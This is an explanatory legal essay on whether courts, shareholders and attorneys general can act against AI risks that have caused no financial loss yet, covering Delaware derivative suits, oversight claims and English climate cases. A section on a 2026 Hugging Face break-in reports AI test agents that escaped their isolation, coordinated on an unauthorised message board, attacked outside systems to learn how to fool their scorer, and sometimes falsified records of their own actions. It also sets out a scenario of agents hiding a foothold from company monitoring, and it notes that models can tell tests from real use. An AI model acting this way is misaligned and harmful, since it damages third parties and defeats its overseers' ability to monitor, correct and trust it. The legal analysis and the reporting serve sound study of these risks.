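# Legal enforcement against AI risks that have caused no financial loss yet

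## Why is harm without present loss hard to bring to court?

Civil courts in the United States deal with accidents mostly after they have happened. An injured person sues whoever caused the injury, proves the injury and its cause, and collects compensation. The prospect of paying gives companies a reason to take care beforehand, but they pay nothing until harm occurs.

Some of the dangers that researchers associate with advanced AI are hard to bring to court before they cause harm. A catastrophic risk (a risk of mass death or very large damage from one incident) may have caused no present financial loss, meaning money or property that the plaintiff, or the company on whose behalf the plaintiff sues, has already lost. If the catastrophe does happen, the people with the strongest claims may be dead and the company responsible may be bankrupt. Whether anyone can use the law against dangerous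 conduct before then depends a good deal on where they sue. In the United States, the two states whose law matters most are Delaware, where many large companies incorporate, and California, where several leading AI developers have their headquarters.

### Four situations

Harm without present financial loss covers four situations, which lawyers would treat quite differently.

The most basic kind of harm without present loss is an unrealised risk, where a company makes a disaster more likely but the disaster has not happened. Suppose, with invented figures, that a way of training AI models carries a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion of damage. Multiplying the two gives an expected cost to the rest of the world of $1 billion a year. Yet in 999 years out of 1,000 nobody could show the actual loss that a claim for damages needs.

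A near miss is an incident that caused little damage but shows that a much worse one was possible. A plaintiff is in a better position here than with a bare risk, because there is a date, a record and often a victim, so the court need not rely on forecasts alone. But damages are limited to the victim's small loss, because nobody can recover for a larger loss that did not happen.

Non-financial harm is harm that has already happened to people's bodies, minds or privacy. Courts have awarded damages for injury and death for centuries, so they are familiar with much of this category. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that at least eight states had already sued OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, alleging among other things that the chatbot harms children and has coached people to kill themselves. A court hearing such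 a case can readily treat a death as an injury, but it will still have to decide what caused the death and who was at fault. Diffuse harms, such as a general loss of privacy, are much harder for a court to assess.

The last situation is a catastrophe after which nobody can sue or nobody can pay. A company that owes more than it owns is judgment-proof, so the threat of damages deters it less than the size of the harm warrants. In the extreme case, no functioning court remains. Legal pressure therefore has to come before the catastrophe, when the case still looks like an unrealised risk or a near miss.

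### Who may sue, for what injury, and for what remedy

Every legal route against a dangerous practice raises three questions: who may sue, what injury that party must show, and what the court can order. Lawyers largely treat the first as a question of standing, the requirement that a plaintiff have a stake in the dispute that the court recognises. The answers depend on whose injury the case is about.

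Most plaintiffs sue over their own injury. They must connect the defendant's conduct to that injury, and they keep what they win.

A company can suffer injury too, for instance when its managers' carelessness leads to fines, lost customers or an expensive clean-up. The legal claim for that injury belongs to the company, and its directors normally decide whether to bring it. Since directors seldom sue themselves, the law lets a shareholder bring a derivative suit, which is a suit on the company's behalf, usually against its directors. Any money recovered goes to the company. The usual accusation is breach of fiduciary duty, the legal duty of directors and officers to act with care and loyalty for someone else's benefit. Outsiders whom the company endangers are not parties to the suit, and the danger to them matters mainly for the harm it does, or might do, to the company.

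An attorney general who sues on behalf of the public does not have to show that the state itself has lost money. Depending on the law it invokes, the state may have to prove that the defendant violated a statute or created a public nuisance, which is an unreasonable interference with a right shared by the public.

Remedies differ in how much they depend on loss. Damages are meant to equal it. A preventive injunction is a court order that stops conduct before it causes harm, and the plaintiff generally has to persuade the judge that the harm is likely and that money could not repair it later. Statutes set civil penalties per violation, whether or not a victim has lost money. Surrender of profits is based on the defendant's gain rather than the victim's loss. The last three remedies are therefore available in principle without present financial loss, but private plaintiffs mostly sue for damages,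 and penalties usually go to public authorities.

### Why courts require a loss

The requirement has reasons behind it, and a proposal to relax it should meet them.

One reason is that courts handle concrete disputes well and general ones poorly. A person who has suffered a loss can present facts about what happened, when and to whom, which the defendant has every incentive to contest, whereas a person worried about future harm presents predictions. The Constitution limits federal courts to concrete disputes, while state courts, including California's, apply their own rules.

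Courts also use loss to measure damages. Without it, a judge would have to put a dollar value on a risk, and there is no agreed probability of an AI catastrophe. If the chance in the example above were 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 1,000, the yearly expected cost would fall from $1 billion to $100 million, and two honest experts could easily differ by more than that factor of ten. A company could also pay twice. If it paid for the risk this year and caused the accident next year, it would owe compensation for the accident too, unless the court found a way to credit the earlier payment.

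Another difficulty is the number of possible suits, because a catastrophic risk falls on nearly everybody. If exposure to the risk were enough to sue, millions of people could bring cases over a single training run in many courts and obtain contradictory orders. Requiring a loss limits suits to people whom the conduct has actually affected.

The remaining reason is that courts defer to legislatures. Whether society should accept a risky technology for the sake of its benefits looks like a question for elected bodies, and AI companies make this argument in court. MLex, a legal news service, quotes OpenAI telling a court that a plaintiff's grievances were "policy issues" which it could not resolve without "balancing competing society-wide policy interests". Some suits invite this reply. MLex also reported that a plaintiff named Hunt asked a court to bar OpenAI from offering its products in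 Hawaii at all. *Why I’m Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*, a plaintiff's account of a federal suit published in Scientific American, lists among the dangers to Hawaii the disruption of professional jobs over five to seven years and the misuse of its cultural knowledge. The plaintiff answers the argument for deference by saying that the president and Congress have done nothing to regulate AI. That may be a fair complaint about Congress, but it does not make a judge any better placed to decide how many jobs a state should risk.

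These reasons are persuasive for ordinary accidents, because money can put right most of the harm that waiting allows. They are weaker when the harm is irreversible, and compensation is impossible if nobody survives to receive it. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers. If they act too early, they may entrench measures that do not work, and if they wait for conclusive data, they may leave society exposed to serious harm. Judges face a version of this dilemma. A mistaken injunction delays a product that may be very valuable, but the court can lift the injunction, whereas it cannot undo a catastrophe. Waiting may not improve the evidence either, because the report also says that AI models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous abilities could escape notice before release.

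The four reasons also vary in strength from one kind of case to another. The difficulty of measuring damages is no objection to an injunction. The fear of a flood of suits has little force when the only plaintiff is an attorney general. A well-documented near miss largely answers the objection that there is no concrete dispute. Deference to the legislature is the hardest of the four to overcome, but it becomes a reason for enforcement once the legislature has passed a statute that forbids the conduct.

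### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform where developers share AI models and data. An agent is an AI model that uses software tools to carry out a task over many steps, without a person directing each step. Few AI incidents are as fully documented in public.

OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws, with fewer safeguards than its public products have so that it could measure the models' full ability. It intended the agents to have no access to the internet or to each other. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents got around both restrictions and compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems as well as Hugging Face's. No human had directed them to do so. OpenAI called the episode a "warning shot".

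Fault in law often depends on what a defendant knew beforehand, and OpenAI had warning signs in the weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI traced the first unauthorised messages between agents to May and acknowledged that an internal team had noticed some of this activity, along with forbidden internet access, late that month. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff on call connected it to the test but decided that the test did not need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Another alert on 5 July led staff to evidence that agents had gained administrator-level control of an internal service. OpenAI took the service offline, made repairs and resumed testing on 7 July. The agents were back on the internet the next day, and between 11 and 13 July they compromised parts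 of the systems that run Hugging Face's platform. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July, linked it to Hugging Face on the 20th and disclosed its role on the 21st. It conceded that, with hindsight, some of the early signals could have prompted a faster response.

OpenAI also let two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, work on its premises for six days in all. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. Judging by the agents' recorded reasoning, the attack's main aim was to learn how the automated scorer worked in order to fool it. Agents took part even though they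 recognised that it was outside their assigned task. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had falsified some of the record of their own actions, though only on a small scale, and a future plaintiff would have to rely on records of this kind.

The investigation dealt almost entirely with the week from 7 to 13 July. OpenAI could redact non-public information, but Wijk and colleagues state that, beyond the redactions they flag, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary under the same title, says the agreement with OpenAI did not cover how well the safeguards worked, how far the security compromise extended, or how good the company's own inquiry and planned remedies were. A negligence case would depend on much the same points, for which the public has mainly OpenAI's account. Outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, helped check parts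 of that account.

Hugging Face bore the most direct costs. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published before the company knew whose agents were responsible, reports access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but no evidence of tampering with the public models on its platform. The company had to rebuild the affected machines, replace credentials, hire forensic specialists and report the matter to the police. It gave no figure for the cost of this work. Axios reported that the agents also got into systems belonging to a customer of the cloud company Modal Labs and into an account at another service. OpenAI spent 3 million hours of computing time on its inquiry, which Forlini (2026), in *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis*, valued at $4 million to $15 million on the advice of three infrastructure experts. This may not be a new loss, because OpenAI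 could have taken the computing power from its existing research budget.

Those sums are modest next to what people feared. Forlini cites security experts who expect such events to continue, and suggests that the next target could be a bank or a hospital. Cotra (2026), one of the investigators, went much further in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, giving a personal view that, compared with the cheating known from six months earlier, the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". The argument is that agents willing to cooperate on this scale might next try to keep a hidden foothold inside an AI company, protect it from the company's monitoring, and draw newer and more capable models into it. Cotra expected agents to be capable of establishing such a foothold within about six months. This is an extrapolation from one incident, and there is no precedent for the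 later steps, in which the agents come to control the company and then exploit governments' dependence on AI.

The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it* notes that security researchers blamed human error, namely OpenAI's apparent failure to isolate the test properly, and suggests that this explanation would be less damaging for OpenAI. That may be true in public debate, but in court it could well be more damaging, because a badly secured test is the sort of carelessness that negligence law covers, whereas a wholly unforeseeable escape might be nobody's fault.

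The incident is best classed as a near miss that also caused a small ordinary loss. It involved a non-financial harm, because the agents saw private data, and an unrealised risk from the training of still more capable models, but it matters mainly because it suggested that worse harm was possible. Hugging Face could claim for its clean-up but not for attacks that never happened, such as one on a hospital. Instead of suing, its chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI for the agents' records and for $100 million of computing power to build cyber defences. That figure was not based on any loss, and OpenAI had no obligation to pay it. Novak (2026) reports in *Hugging Face Doesn’t Want to Sue OpenAI. It Does Want $100 Million* that Delangue, asked on television about legal action, said his company of about 200 people had neither the legal resources nor the will for it.

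California sued in November 2026. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* argues that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from unsafe experiments. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a New York nonprofit, had already sued on 29 September. *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) reports that LASST seeks no damages, only an order barring OpenAI and its agents from entering computer systems without authorisation. Hugging Face is not a party. To establish standing, LASST says that it had to divert staff and money to deal with the hack, so even a suit meant only to prevent future incidents relies on a past expense. OpenAI calls the case "completely without merit".

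## Can shareholders sue over a loss the company has not suffered?

To sue over the Hugging Face break-in, LASST had to point to money it had spent. A shareholder can bring a derivative suit against an AI company's directors without showing such an expense, but in most cases the company must have suffered a loss.

### How a Delaware suit proceeds

The plaintiff must own shares and must have owned them when the directors did what the suit is about, so someone who buys a share today generally cannot sue over a training run that the board approved last year. A plaintiff whose shares are eliminated in a merger usually loses the right to continue the suit. Delaware sets no minimum holding for an ordinary derivative suit, so one share is enough, but it does set a minimum for suits over a public benefit corporation's duty to balance interests.

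Next the plaintiff needs evidence. Courts seldom make a company hand over documents in a derivative suit until the complaint has survived a motion to dismiss, so shareholders first turn to Section 220 of Delaware's corporation statute. It lets them inspect company records for a proper purpose, such as investigating wrongdoing that they have a credible basis to suspect. SB 21, which amended the statute in March 2025, mostly confines inspection to formal records, such as the charter, board minutes, the papers directors received for board meetings and recent annual accounts. A shareholder who wants other records, such as emails, must usually show a compelling need and prove by clear and convincing evidence that those specific records are essential.

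The restriction matters for AI because warnings tend to arise far below the board. When OpenAI's on-call staff let the test continue on 27 June, any reasons they gave were probably in the kind of messages that shareholders now struggle to obtain. Board minutes would still show whether anybody told the directors. If the minutes don't mention the subject, a judge may infer that the board never discussed it, which can help the plaintiff.

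Because the claim belongs to the company, the shareholder must either ask the board to bring it (lawyers call this making a demand) or show that asking would be futile. Most plaintiffs choose the second course. Under Delaware case law a shareholder who makes a demand concedes that the board is fit to consider it, and courts rarely overturn a board's refusal. In *United Food and Commercial Workers Union v. Zuckerberg* (2021), the Delaware Supreme Court settled on three questions, which a judge asks about each director separately:

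- Did the director receive a material personal benefit from the alleged misconduct?
- Does the director face a substantial likelihood of liability on any of the claims?
- Does the director lack independence from someone who received such a benefit or faces such liability?

Demand is futile if the answer to any of the questions is yes for at least half of the board. The plaintiff in *United Food* failed this test, even though Facebook had a clear financial loss to recover. It had spent roughly $90 million on litigation over a plan, later dropped, to issue non-voting shares.

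Parties often fight the whole case at this point. Law360's *UiPath Execs, Investor Clash Over Bid To Ax Derivative Suit* describes a hearing at which directors and executives of UiPath, an automation software company, asked the Court of Chancery, Delaware's specialist business court, to dismiss a suit alleging insider trading and misleading statements. The shareholder answered that the board had too many conflicts of interest to decide fairly whether the company should sue.

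The court's rules require the plaintiff to meet this test with specific facts about individual directors, without the documents that an ordinary plaintiff could later demand. This is even harder when the claim concerns a safety failure, because most large Delaware companies have a charter clause that frees directors from paying damages for carelessness alone. In practice, then, a substantial likelihood of liability means a likelihood that the directors acted in bad faith. Directors who neglected a danger without personally profiting from it will seldom fail the test's other two questions.

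If a plaintiff overcomes these obstacles and the company recovers $100 million, a shareholder with 0.01% of the shares gains about $10,000, before legal costs. The lawyers are paid from the recovery, or by the company if the suit has brought it some other benefit, so they largely decide which suits get filed. If a danger has not cost the company anything, a suit over it produces no recovery to pay them from.

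### Whose injury counts

In *Tooley v. Donaldson, Lufkin & Jenrette* (2004), the Delaware Supreme Court set the basic rule for distinguishing a derivative claim from a shareholder's personal claim. A judge asks who suffered the alleged harm and who would benefit from the remedy. In a derivative suit, the answer to both questions is the company, not people outside it.

This rule is hard to apply to a loss that is only likely. In *Brenner v. Albrecht* (2012), the Court of Chancery paused a derivative suit because the damages depended largely on the outcome of another pending case against the company. A catastrophe that may never happen is much less certain than the outcome of a pending lawsuit.

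The size of the company's expected loss is also a problem for shareholders. Suppose the developer of the invented training method in the earlier example, which has an expected cost to the rest of the world of $1 billion a year, is worth $100 billion. The company cannot lose more than everything it has, so at annual odds of 1 in 1,000 its own expected loss is at most $100 million a year. If the method adds $300 million to annual profit, the company has an expected net gain of at least $200 million a year, and a shareholder suing in its name would have to explain how it has been injured.

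Shareholders can try to avoid this difficulty by arguing that they are injured as owners of other companies. Most large investors hold shares in hundreds of firms, and a disaster caused by one of them would reduce the value of the rest. James McRitchie, a Meta shareholder, made this argument in Delaware. His complaint alleged that Meta's practices raised its own share price but damaged the wider economy, and therefore the portfolios of diversified shareholders. Its examples included harm to teenagers' mental health and false information about vaccines. Institutions owned 75% of Meta's publicly traded shares, and McRitchie wanted directors to manage the company for such investors. If the court had agreed, Mark Zuckerberg and the other directors, whose wealth was concentrated in Meta, would have had a conflict of interest and would have had to prove that their decisions were entirely fair.

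Vice Chancellor Laster (2024) dismissed *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg* because directors owe duties to shareholders as investors in the company they direct, not as holders of other companies' stock. No earlier Delaware decision had stated this rule, which Laster suggested was because it was taken for granted ("fish don't talk about water"). He accepted that a company can profit by polluting if the law does not make it pay for the pollution, and mentioned regulation and taxes among the remedies. He doubted that a duty to diversified investors would work better, and added that Delaware Supreme Court precedent would prevent a trial judge from adopting one anyway.

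McRitchie's theory fits catastrophic risk better than most of the harms in the complaint. An investor can sell shares in a social media company, but no choice of shares protects against a disaster that damages the whole economy. The ruling nonetheless bars such claims at ordinary Delaware companies, though a company may choose to write a duty to diversified shareholders into its charter. Amending a charter normally requires approval from both the board and shareholders, and at Meta, Zuckerberg controlled the majority of votes with 13.6% of the equity.

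The decision does not stop directors from voluntarily protecting outsiders. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Compulsion No, Opportunity Yes in the Delaware Law of Externalities* (2024) calls the result unsurprising but objects that the decision's broad wording casts doubt on a board's freedom to consider harm to outsiders. That freedom seems likely to survive where directors can link their caution to the company's long-term value. If it does, a board has a good defence against shareholders who object to delaying a dangerous model, and much the same defence against shareholders who object to releasing it.

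### Remedies that do not depend on loss

Courts sometimes enforce fiduciary duties before anyone has lost money. Law360's *Del. Blocks Cloudflare Founder Control Recapitalization* reports that the Court of Chancery barred Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, from a share restructuring meant to preserve its two founders' voting control. The shareholders had shown a reasonable chance of proving that a committee of directors had acted to appease the founders. In November 2026 the Delaware Supreme Court agreed to hear an early appeal, according to a headline listed by CLS Blue Sky Blog. Similarly, Facebook withdrew its share plan shortly before a trial in which shareholders hoped to block it. Most of the $90 million went to the shareholders' lawyers, so lawyers can earn a lot from preventive suits.

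Those disputes, though, were about the shareholders' own votes, and the plaintiffs could point to founders who stood to gain. A decision to train a more capable model does not reduce any shareholder's voting power. To stop it, a shareholder would have to show a probable breach of duty and that the company itself, not just the public, faced irreparable harm. A catastrophe that bankrupted the company would be about as irreparable as corporate harm can be, but the plaintiff would have to persuade a judge that it was likely enough to justify an order, and a 1 in 1,000 chance would probably be too low.

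A court could also award nominal damages, a token sum for a wrong that caused no measurable loss. An award puts the breach on record and can support a claim for legal fees, but it would hardly change the behaviour of a company spending billions on computing power.

Making directors give up their gains is a stronger remedy. In *Thorpe v. CERBCO* (1996), two brothers were directors and controlling shareholders of CERBCO, a holding company. When a buyer approached them about purchasing one of CERBCO's subsidiaries, they tried to sell the buyer their own controlling shares in CERBCO instead, but the sale fell through. CERBCO could not recover damages for the lost opportunity, because the brothers were entitled as shareholders to vote against selling the subsidiary. The Delaware Supreme Court still made them give up the $75,000 that the buyer had paid them for a letter of intent and repay the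 company's expenses. A disloyal director may not keep the profit, even if the company lost nothing.

English law has a comparable rule. McGaughey (2025), in *Fossil fuel divestment, directors’ duties, and derivative claims*, describes *Industrial Development Consultants v. Cooley* (1972) as a derivative claim without loss. In that case, a managing director had to hand over the profit from a contract that the company would probably not have won. The company was the plaintiff, however, so the case is better authority on the remedy than on who may seek it.

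This remedy usually does not fit AI risk because the gain goes to the company. When a developer saves money by testing carelessly, the company keeps the profit, and a derivative suit cannot take it away because any recovery is paid to the company. The remedy would work against a director who pushed through an unsafe release to benefit, for example, a private investment in a supplier. The case is less clear for executives whose bonuses depend on release dates, but courts do not treat ordinary performance pay as disloyalty.

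### Two English cases about climate change

No court seems to have tried a derivative claim about catastrophic AI risk. The closest cases are two English claims about climate change, whose greatest harms also lie in the future and fall mostly on people outside the company. In England, a judge decides at the start whether a derivative claim may continue, a step that serves roughly the same purpose as Delaware's demand rule.

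ClientEarth, an environmental charity with 27 shares in Shell, sued the oil company's directors over their plan to reach net zero emissions by 2050. It argued that the plan lacked adequate interim targets and left Shell exposed to a collapse in the value of its fossil fuel business, and that the directors were not preparing to comply with a Dutch court's order to cut emissions by 45% by 2030. ClientEarth asked for a declaration that the directors had breached their duties and an injunction requiring them to adopt a lawful climate strategy and obey the Dutch order, but it did not ask for damages. In *ClientEarth v Shell Plc* (2023), Mr Justice Trower refused permission for the claim to continue, first without a hearing in May and again after a hearing in July.

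The claim failed over the directors' response to climate risks, not for lack of a present loss. The English statute covers proposed acts as well as past ones, and Trower accepted that ClientEarth had made out an initial case that Shell faced material and foreseeable risks from climate change. Shell broadly agreed that it did. But ClientEarth also had to show that the directors had no reasonable basis for thinking their actions were in Shell's interests, and it offered no admissible expert evidence of this. Its main witness was one of its own lawyers, who disclaimed expertise in climate science and oil prices. There was also no universally accepted method for reaching the targets. Above all, ClientEarth had looked at one risk, whereas directors must balance many, and Trower called that balancing "a classic management decision with which the court is ill-equipped to interfere".

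Trower also rejected the remedies ClientEarth sought. He considered an order to adopt a strategy "in compliance with" the directors' duties too imprecise to enforce, because the parties would keep returning to court to argue about whether Shell was obeying it. He thought a declaration would serve no legal purpose, and that shareholders who wanted to criticise the board could do so by voting. Shareholders had backed the board's strategy with 88.4% of votes in 2021 and 80% in 2022, while ClientEarth's declared supporters held about 0.17% of the shares. Trower inferred from ClientEarth's own tiny holding that its real aim was to advance a policy agenda, which counted against its good faith, however sincerely it believed that the claim would help Shell. Global Relay's *Court stymies climate claim against Shell's directors* reports that ClientEarth sought permission to appeal. The Court of Appeal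 later refused it.

An AI safety group that bought a few shares in a developer would face most of these objections. Experts disagree about how to measure catastrophic AI risk at least as much as oil analysts disagree about the path to net zero. The group could improve its chances by recruiting a large pension fund as plaintiff and by seeking a narrower order than one requiring a safe strategy. For example, a judge could supervise an order not to test hacking agents until an outside firm has checked their isolation from the internet. The group would still have to show that no reasonable board would go without such a check.

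The other case depended on the question of loss. Ewan McGaughey and Neil Davies, two academics, belonged to the Universities Superannuation Scheme (USS), one of the UK's largest pension schemes. In October 2021 they sued the directors of its trustee company, partly over cuts to pensions and partly because the directors had no plan to sell the scheme's fossil fuel investments. They asked the court to declare that the lack of a plan breached the directors' duties and had caused, or would cause, the company loss. The academics were not shareholders of the company, whose only members were its directors, so they had to rely on older judge-made rules instead of the statute that ClientEarth used.

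Under those rules, *No green light (yet) for climate actions* (Pugh and Short, 2022) explains, the company must have suffered a loss and the claimants must have suffered a loss that reflects it. In May 2022, Mr Justice Leech found neither loss. The claimants had not identified which investments the trustee should have sold, when it should have done so, or what difference a sale would have made. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2022) reports that he was not satisfied that the trustee company had suffered any immediate financial loss. He also thought that the investment policy was well within the directors' discretion and that the proposed declaration was too vague.

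The Court of Appeal agreed in July 2023. Lady Justice Asplin held that there was no initial case of loss to the company, so the claim fell "at the first hurdle". She saw matching losses to the claimant and the company as an easy way to make sure that their interests were aligned. According to Climate Case Chart's *McGaughey & Davies v. Universities Superannuation Scheme Limited*, the court also thought that the academics should have sued the trustee directly for breach of trust instead of bringing a derivative claim. Mondaq's *Court of Appeal rejects second major attempt at a climate-related derivative action* concludes more generally that derivative claims are unsuitable where a direct challenge is available. The court dismissed the appeal in full and, according to USS (2023), ordered the claimants to pay costs.

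McGaughey contends that the court ignored evidence of loss. Fossil fuels had earned less than renewable energy over ten years, and USS had to sell or give up most of its £450 million of Russian assets after Russia invaded Ukraine. The comparison with renewables is relevant, but it does not show what this fund would have earned with a different plan. The Russian losses came from a war, so they are weak evidence about climate policy. McGaughey's legal objection is better. Directors can breach their duty to use their powers for proper purposes without causing any loss, and the statute that lets shareholders sue does not require loss, so it is odd for judges to require it of people the statute does not cover.

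Neither ruling binds a Delaware court. If anything, English law gave the claimants more help than Delaware law would have, because an English statute requires company directors to consider long-term consequences and the effect of the business on the community and the environment. Delaware has no such statute for ordinary companies.

### Derivative suits over AI so far

Shareholders have begun to bring derivative suits about AI, but over costs that companies had already begun to incur. In April 2026 a shareholder sued 14 current and former directors and officers of Adobe for allegedly letting the company train small language models on pirated books. According to The D&O Diary, a blog on directors' and officers' liability, copyright holders had already sued Adobe, and the shareholder alleged that the share price fell by more than 25% after the first of those suits. The shareholder is seeking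 damages and reforms to the company's governance.

A fall in share price is strictly the shareholders' loss, but plaintiffs cite it as a sign that the company has also suffered a loss. In Adobe's case the sign is ambiguous, because the complaint also links the chief executive's departure in March 2026 to a failed AI strategy, which could explain part of the fall without any copyright problem.

A shareholder filed a similar suit against Microsoft's directors and officers on 30 June 2026. Authors and publishers had been suing the company for infringement since 2023, and the shareholder alleged "substantial damage" from that infringement and from misleading statements about Microsoft's AI products, according to The D&O Diary's *New Microsoft Derivative Lawsuit* (2026). The plaintiff in the suit over Alphabet, Google's parent company, complained of a costly "tidal wave of litigation" over copyright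 and biometric data, according to Law360's *Alphabet Board Accused Of Ignoring 'Blazing Red' AI Flags*. ABA Journal's *Big Tech companies facing new wave of lawsuits over copyright and AI* quotes Ann Lipton, a law professor at the University of Colorado, who expected more such suits "if we start seeing more obvious financial harm".

There appears to be no derivative suit yet over the safety of the most capable AI models, and there is little precedent for one. In Law360's *Operational AI Washing*, lawyers at the firm Akerman noted that no final Delaware decision had applied the law on directors' oversight to failures in governing AI.

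OpenAI has to defend itself against California and LASST over the Hugging Face break-in, and it may have to pay civil penalties. Both costs are losses to the company, and a shareholder could seek to have the directors reimburse it if the other obstacles to such a suit were removed. A state's lawsuit can therefore create the loss that a derivative suit requires, and larger penalties for a near miss increase the amount that the derivative suit can recover.

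### When the company is privately held

Directors of a private Delaware corporation owe the same basic duties as directors of a public one, but few people are in a position to enforce them. The shareholders are mostly founders, employees, venture capital funds and business partners. Many want the company to grow quickly, and an employee who sues risks their career as well as the value of their shares. An advocacy group cannot buy 27 shares on an exchange, and may need the company's consent to buy any.

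Shareholders in a private company also have less information, because the company usually files no quarterly reports with the securities regulator and has no daily share price that would fall on bad news. Section 220 still applies, although companies often ask investors and employees to waive inspection rights by contract. Investors may also promise not to sue. In *New Enterprise Associates 14 v. Rich* (2023), the Court of Chancery accepted that sophisticated investors can waive fiduciary claims over a defined kind of transaction in advance, but not claims that directors harmed them intentionally. If the developer is a limited liability company, Delaware law allows its founding agreement to abolish fiduciary duties altogether.

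Going public removes some of these barriers. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, priced its initial public offering at $83 a share on 18 November 2026, according to another headline on CLS Blue Sky Blog. People who bought shares in the offering can seek to sue in the company's name over what its directors do after the purchase, but generally not over how the company trained and released earlier models.

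## When is a board's neglect of catastrophic risk bad faith?

A shareholder who meets the procedural requirements must still show that the directors breached a duty. Few directors would profit personally from an AI disaster, so the most fitting accusation is probably that they paid no attention to the danger. Delaware lawyers call this an oversight claim, or a *Caremark* claim after the 1996 case that established it. It succeeds only if the directors acted in bad faith, and the parties in these cases argue mostly about what counts as bad faith.

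### Two kinds of oversight claim

Caremark International, a healthcare company, paid about $250 million to resolve allegations that it illegally rewarded doctors for referring patients, and its shareholders sued to make the directors repay the money. When Chancellor William Allen approved a settlement of the suit, he wrote that a board must make sure it receives adequate information about the company's "compliance with law and its business performance". He added that directors would be liable only for "a sustained or systematic failure" of oversight.

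The Delaware Supreme Court adopted Allen's approach in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006) and described two ways a board can fail. Shareholders have a no-system claim if the directors "utterly failed to implement any reporting or information system or controls". They have an ignored-warnings claim if the directors set up a system but consciously failed to monitor it, usually by disregarding clear warnings, which lawyers call red flags.

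For either claim, the directors must have known that they were not doing their job. Zurn (2026), in *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation*, describes the necessary bad faith as "intentional dereliction of duty" or "conscious disregard for one's responsibilities". Gross negligence is not enough, even though Delaware corporate law uses that term for conduct close to recklessness. A director therefore acts in bad faith if they know that nobody tells the board about dangerous AI models and are content to leave it that way, but is only careless if they read a report on such a model and badly misjudge it.

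The distinction matters because a corporate charter can include a clause that spares directors from paying damages for carelessness. In 1985 the Delaware Supreme Court held the directors of Trans Union liable for approving a merger without properly informing themselves. The legislature responded in 1986 with Section 102(b)(7), which permits such clauses but does not let them excuse disloyalty, intentional misconduct, a knowing violation of law or acts "not in good faith". Most states soon followed, according to *Directors Monetary Liability for Actions or Omissions Not in Good Faith* (2009). Because *Stone* treated a bad-faith failure of oversight as disloyalty, these clauses do not protect directors against an oversight claim.

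The clause does not rule out an injunction against merely careless oversight. But a shareholder seeking one would rarely get past the demand rule, because the directors would not risk paying damages.

### Claims that survived dismissal

Oversight claims had little success in their first two decades, but *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) made them a serious threat. Listeria in ice cream from Blue Bell Creameries had killed three people. Meson, a corporate lawyer, recounts that the company's board had no food safety committee and no regular process for hearing about the subject. The Delaware Supreme Court let the case proceed on the claim that the board had no system for monitoring food safety, although nobody had shown that the directors ignored a specific warning. The court described food safety as "mission critical" to the company, which made only ice cream.

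The Court of Chancery applied the same reasoning later that year to Clovis Oncology, whose directors had allegedly failed to make sure the company followed drug regulators' rules on its most important product. In *Teamsters v. Chou* (2020), a subsidiary of the drug distributor AmerisourceBergen had illegally repackaged cancer drugs, and the board had allegedly disregarded years of warnings, including a subpoena from the Justice Department. Stanford Law School's *The Ungovernable Machine*, an undated essay on AI and directors' duties, puts the company's total criminal and civil penalties at $885 million.

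The first Boeing case followed two crashes of the company's 737 MAX aircraft, in 2018 and 2019, that killed 346 people. In 2021, the Delaware Court of Chancery let both a no-system claim and an ignored-warnings claim proceed against the directors in *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation*. The shareholders alleged that the board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety, received no regular safety reports and failed to act on the first crash before the second happened. Boeing received $237.5 million in the settlement and agreed to create a safety committee of independent directors and to keep at least three directors with expertise in aviation, engineering or product safety.

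A company's collapse does not necessarily end an oversight claim. In September 2025 the court allowed the administrator of Teligent's bankruptcy plan to proceed with one against the drug maker's former directors and officers. The court found the alleged conduct "about as close to an utter failure" as it gets, according to Reed Smith's *Delaware Court of Chancery Allows Another Caremark Claim to Proceed Beyond Motion*.

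All these companies had allegedly been through a disaster or broken the law, and they had lost money. No plaintiff sued only because the directors had made a disaster more likely. The decisions also settled very little about what the directors had done, because a judge deciding whether to dismiss a case assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true.

### The Meta trial

Shareholders of Meta, which owns Facebook, were the first to take such claims to trial. Their case arose from the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consulting firm obtained the data of Facebook users. In 2019 the Federal Trade Commission fined Facebook $5 billion for breaking a 2012 agreement to ask users' permission before sharing their data. The shareholders sought at least $7 billion, alleging that the directors had let the violations continue and then agreed to the fine to protect Mark Zuckerberg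 from personal liability.

The trial opened on 16 July 2025, and the parties announced a settlement the next day. Zuckerberg had been due to testify, along with the investors Marc Andreessen and Peter Thiel, both current or former directors. Bloomberg Law's *Meta Deal Cuts Short Landmark Test of Corporate Oversight Law* (2025) notes that no shareholder had ever won on a theory of total lack of oversight, and quotes lawyers who regretted that the settlement prevented a ruling on how far the liability extends.

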